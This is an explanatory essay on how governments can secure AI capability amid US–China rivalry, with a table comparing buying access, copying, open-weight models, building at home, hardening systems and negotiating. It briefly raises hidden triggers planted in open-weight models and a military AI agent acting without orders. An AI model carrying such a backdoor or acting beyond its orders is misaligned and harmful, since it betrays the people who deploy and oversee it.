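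These are the companies' own claims, and benchmark scores show only part of what a model can do. Fugu's result is plausible, since several models that make different mistakes can do better together than any one of them. Sakana AI also didn't have to train a frontier model. But Fugu depends on the models it calls, so if it needs closed American ones, an order like June's could disable it too.

Tulongfeng would have mattered more to Beijing if it had matched Mythos. Chinese officials were reportedly still anxious about Mythos in early August, more than a month after Tulongfeng launched, and AsiaOne reported in October that Chinese companies were still trying to develop their own versions of Mythos. Anthropic found Z.ai's GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. By October, GLM-5.3 was probably a better answer to Mythos than Tulongfeng, whose claim was untested.

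Allied governments mostly kept seeking access to Mythos, and the EU's cybersecurity agency got it in September. Some European politicians also called for home-grown models, but it would take much more than political support to produce one that hospitals and banks would choose over Claude.

The final training run for a model like GPT-5 would take about 46 million H100 hours and cost roughly $93 million, assuming chips run at 40% of their top speed and rent for $2 an hour. Many governments could afford that, but the research leading up to such a run costs far more. The resulting model would still score lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than Kimi K3, which a government can download for free.

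Many developers already use cheaper Chinese models. In the first week of September, Chinese models were used more than American ones for the 19th week in a row on OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to many companies' models, according to Chen and Li. OpenRouter's figures don't measure worldwide use, because most large customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud company. But they suggest that people who can switch easily often pick Chinese models, perhaps more because of price than because of Washington's export policy.

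### Comparing a government's options

The options differ most in how soon they help and in what the rival can see or take away. The amounts in this table are the rough estimates given above for the Chinese campaigns, a stolen model and the training run.

| Option | Cost | Time before it helps | Exposure to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying access | Payment for each use | Hours | The owner sees the questions and can end access |
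| Copying | $3 million to $19 million for three months of answers, plus training | Weeks to months | The owner can close accounts, spoil answers or seek sanctions |
| Adopting open-weight models | About $700,000 a year in chips for a small team | Days to weeks | The developer sees nothing but may have planted a trigger |
| Building at home | About $93 million for one large training run, and far more for research | Years | Low, apart from imported chips |
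| Hardening one's own systems | Mostly skilled staff | Weeks for the worst flaws, then continuous work | Low, unless defenders use the rival's closed model |
| Negotiating | Concessions in trade or policy | Months to years | The rival may break its word |

Buying access makes sense for most hospitals, companies and researchers in friendly countries. They get the best model they can buy without building a data centre, and an occasional interruption harms them less than going without the model every day would. But the interruption could come during a crisis, when the two governments are most likely to quarrel and users most need the model. A government can reduce this risk by keeping a downloaded model ready and practising the switch to it. It can't stop the provider from reading the questions it sends, which rules out using bought access for most military work.

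Copying is cheap and its benefits outlast the access, so a country with good laboratories and bad relations with the model's owner may find it hard to resist. It does little for a country without a strong base model and plenty of chips. Japan or France would also be cheating an ally whose courts and export officials can act against their companies. Copying suits China better than almost any other country, but even China now risks losing its overseas computing, partly because of the dispute.

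An open-weight model is the quickest way to get AI that a rival can't switch off, but the rival could still restrict later versions. At present the best downloadable models come from a few Chinese companies, and under the October draft the most capable new releases would need a licence. Licences would be granted automatically, but officials could later decide to review them. The risk of hidden triggers also makes these models a bad choice for weapons and control systems.

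A country has full control over a model's training data, methods and future versions only if it builds the model itself. A smaller national laboratory is also useful because its engineers can test and adapt other countries' models. The East German industries that were already closer to the frontier gained most from stolen technology, and the same may be true of borrowed models. However, a national champion can receive funding for years and still produce worse models than those that are available for free. Unless the country can also make advanced chips, it still depends on the United States and Taiwan for hardware. For most governments, adapting an open model at home is a better use of the money than training a frontier model from scratch.

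Hardening its own systems helps a country regardless of who leads in AI. Once a bank has fixed a flaw, neither Mythos nor GLM-5.3 can exploit it, and the bank doesn't need anyone's permission to make the repair. Chinese ministries can also use GLM-5.3 to search their software for flaws without showing that software to Anthropic. Repairs don't give a country a better model, though, and an attacker with a stronger one may find flaws that the defenders missed. Old equipment in factories and power stations can also be very slow to replace. Even so, repairs seem the safest first investment for a worried government, since they will still be useful if relations improve.

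Negotiation can deal with dangers that a better model wouldn't remove, such as a military agent acting without orders or an incident that one side mistakes for an attack. The notification channel agreed in September could help with the second danger, and neither country has to give up any capability in order to use it. Access is harder to negotiate because the country with the better model has little reason to grant it and can withdraw it later. Limits on military use are more acceptable to both sides, but a government can break them in secret.

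A government that expects to lose access to a rival's technology again may prefer an inferior domestic product, even when the rival is willing to sell. Washington has agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but Bessent says China has ordered few of them because it is trying to build its own.
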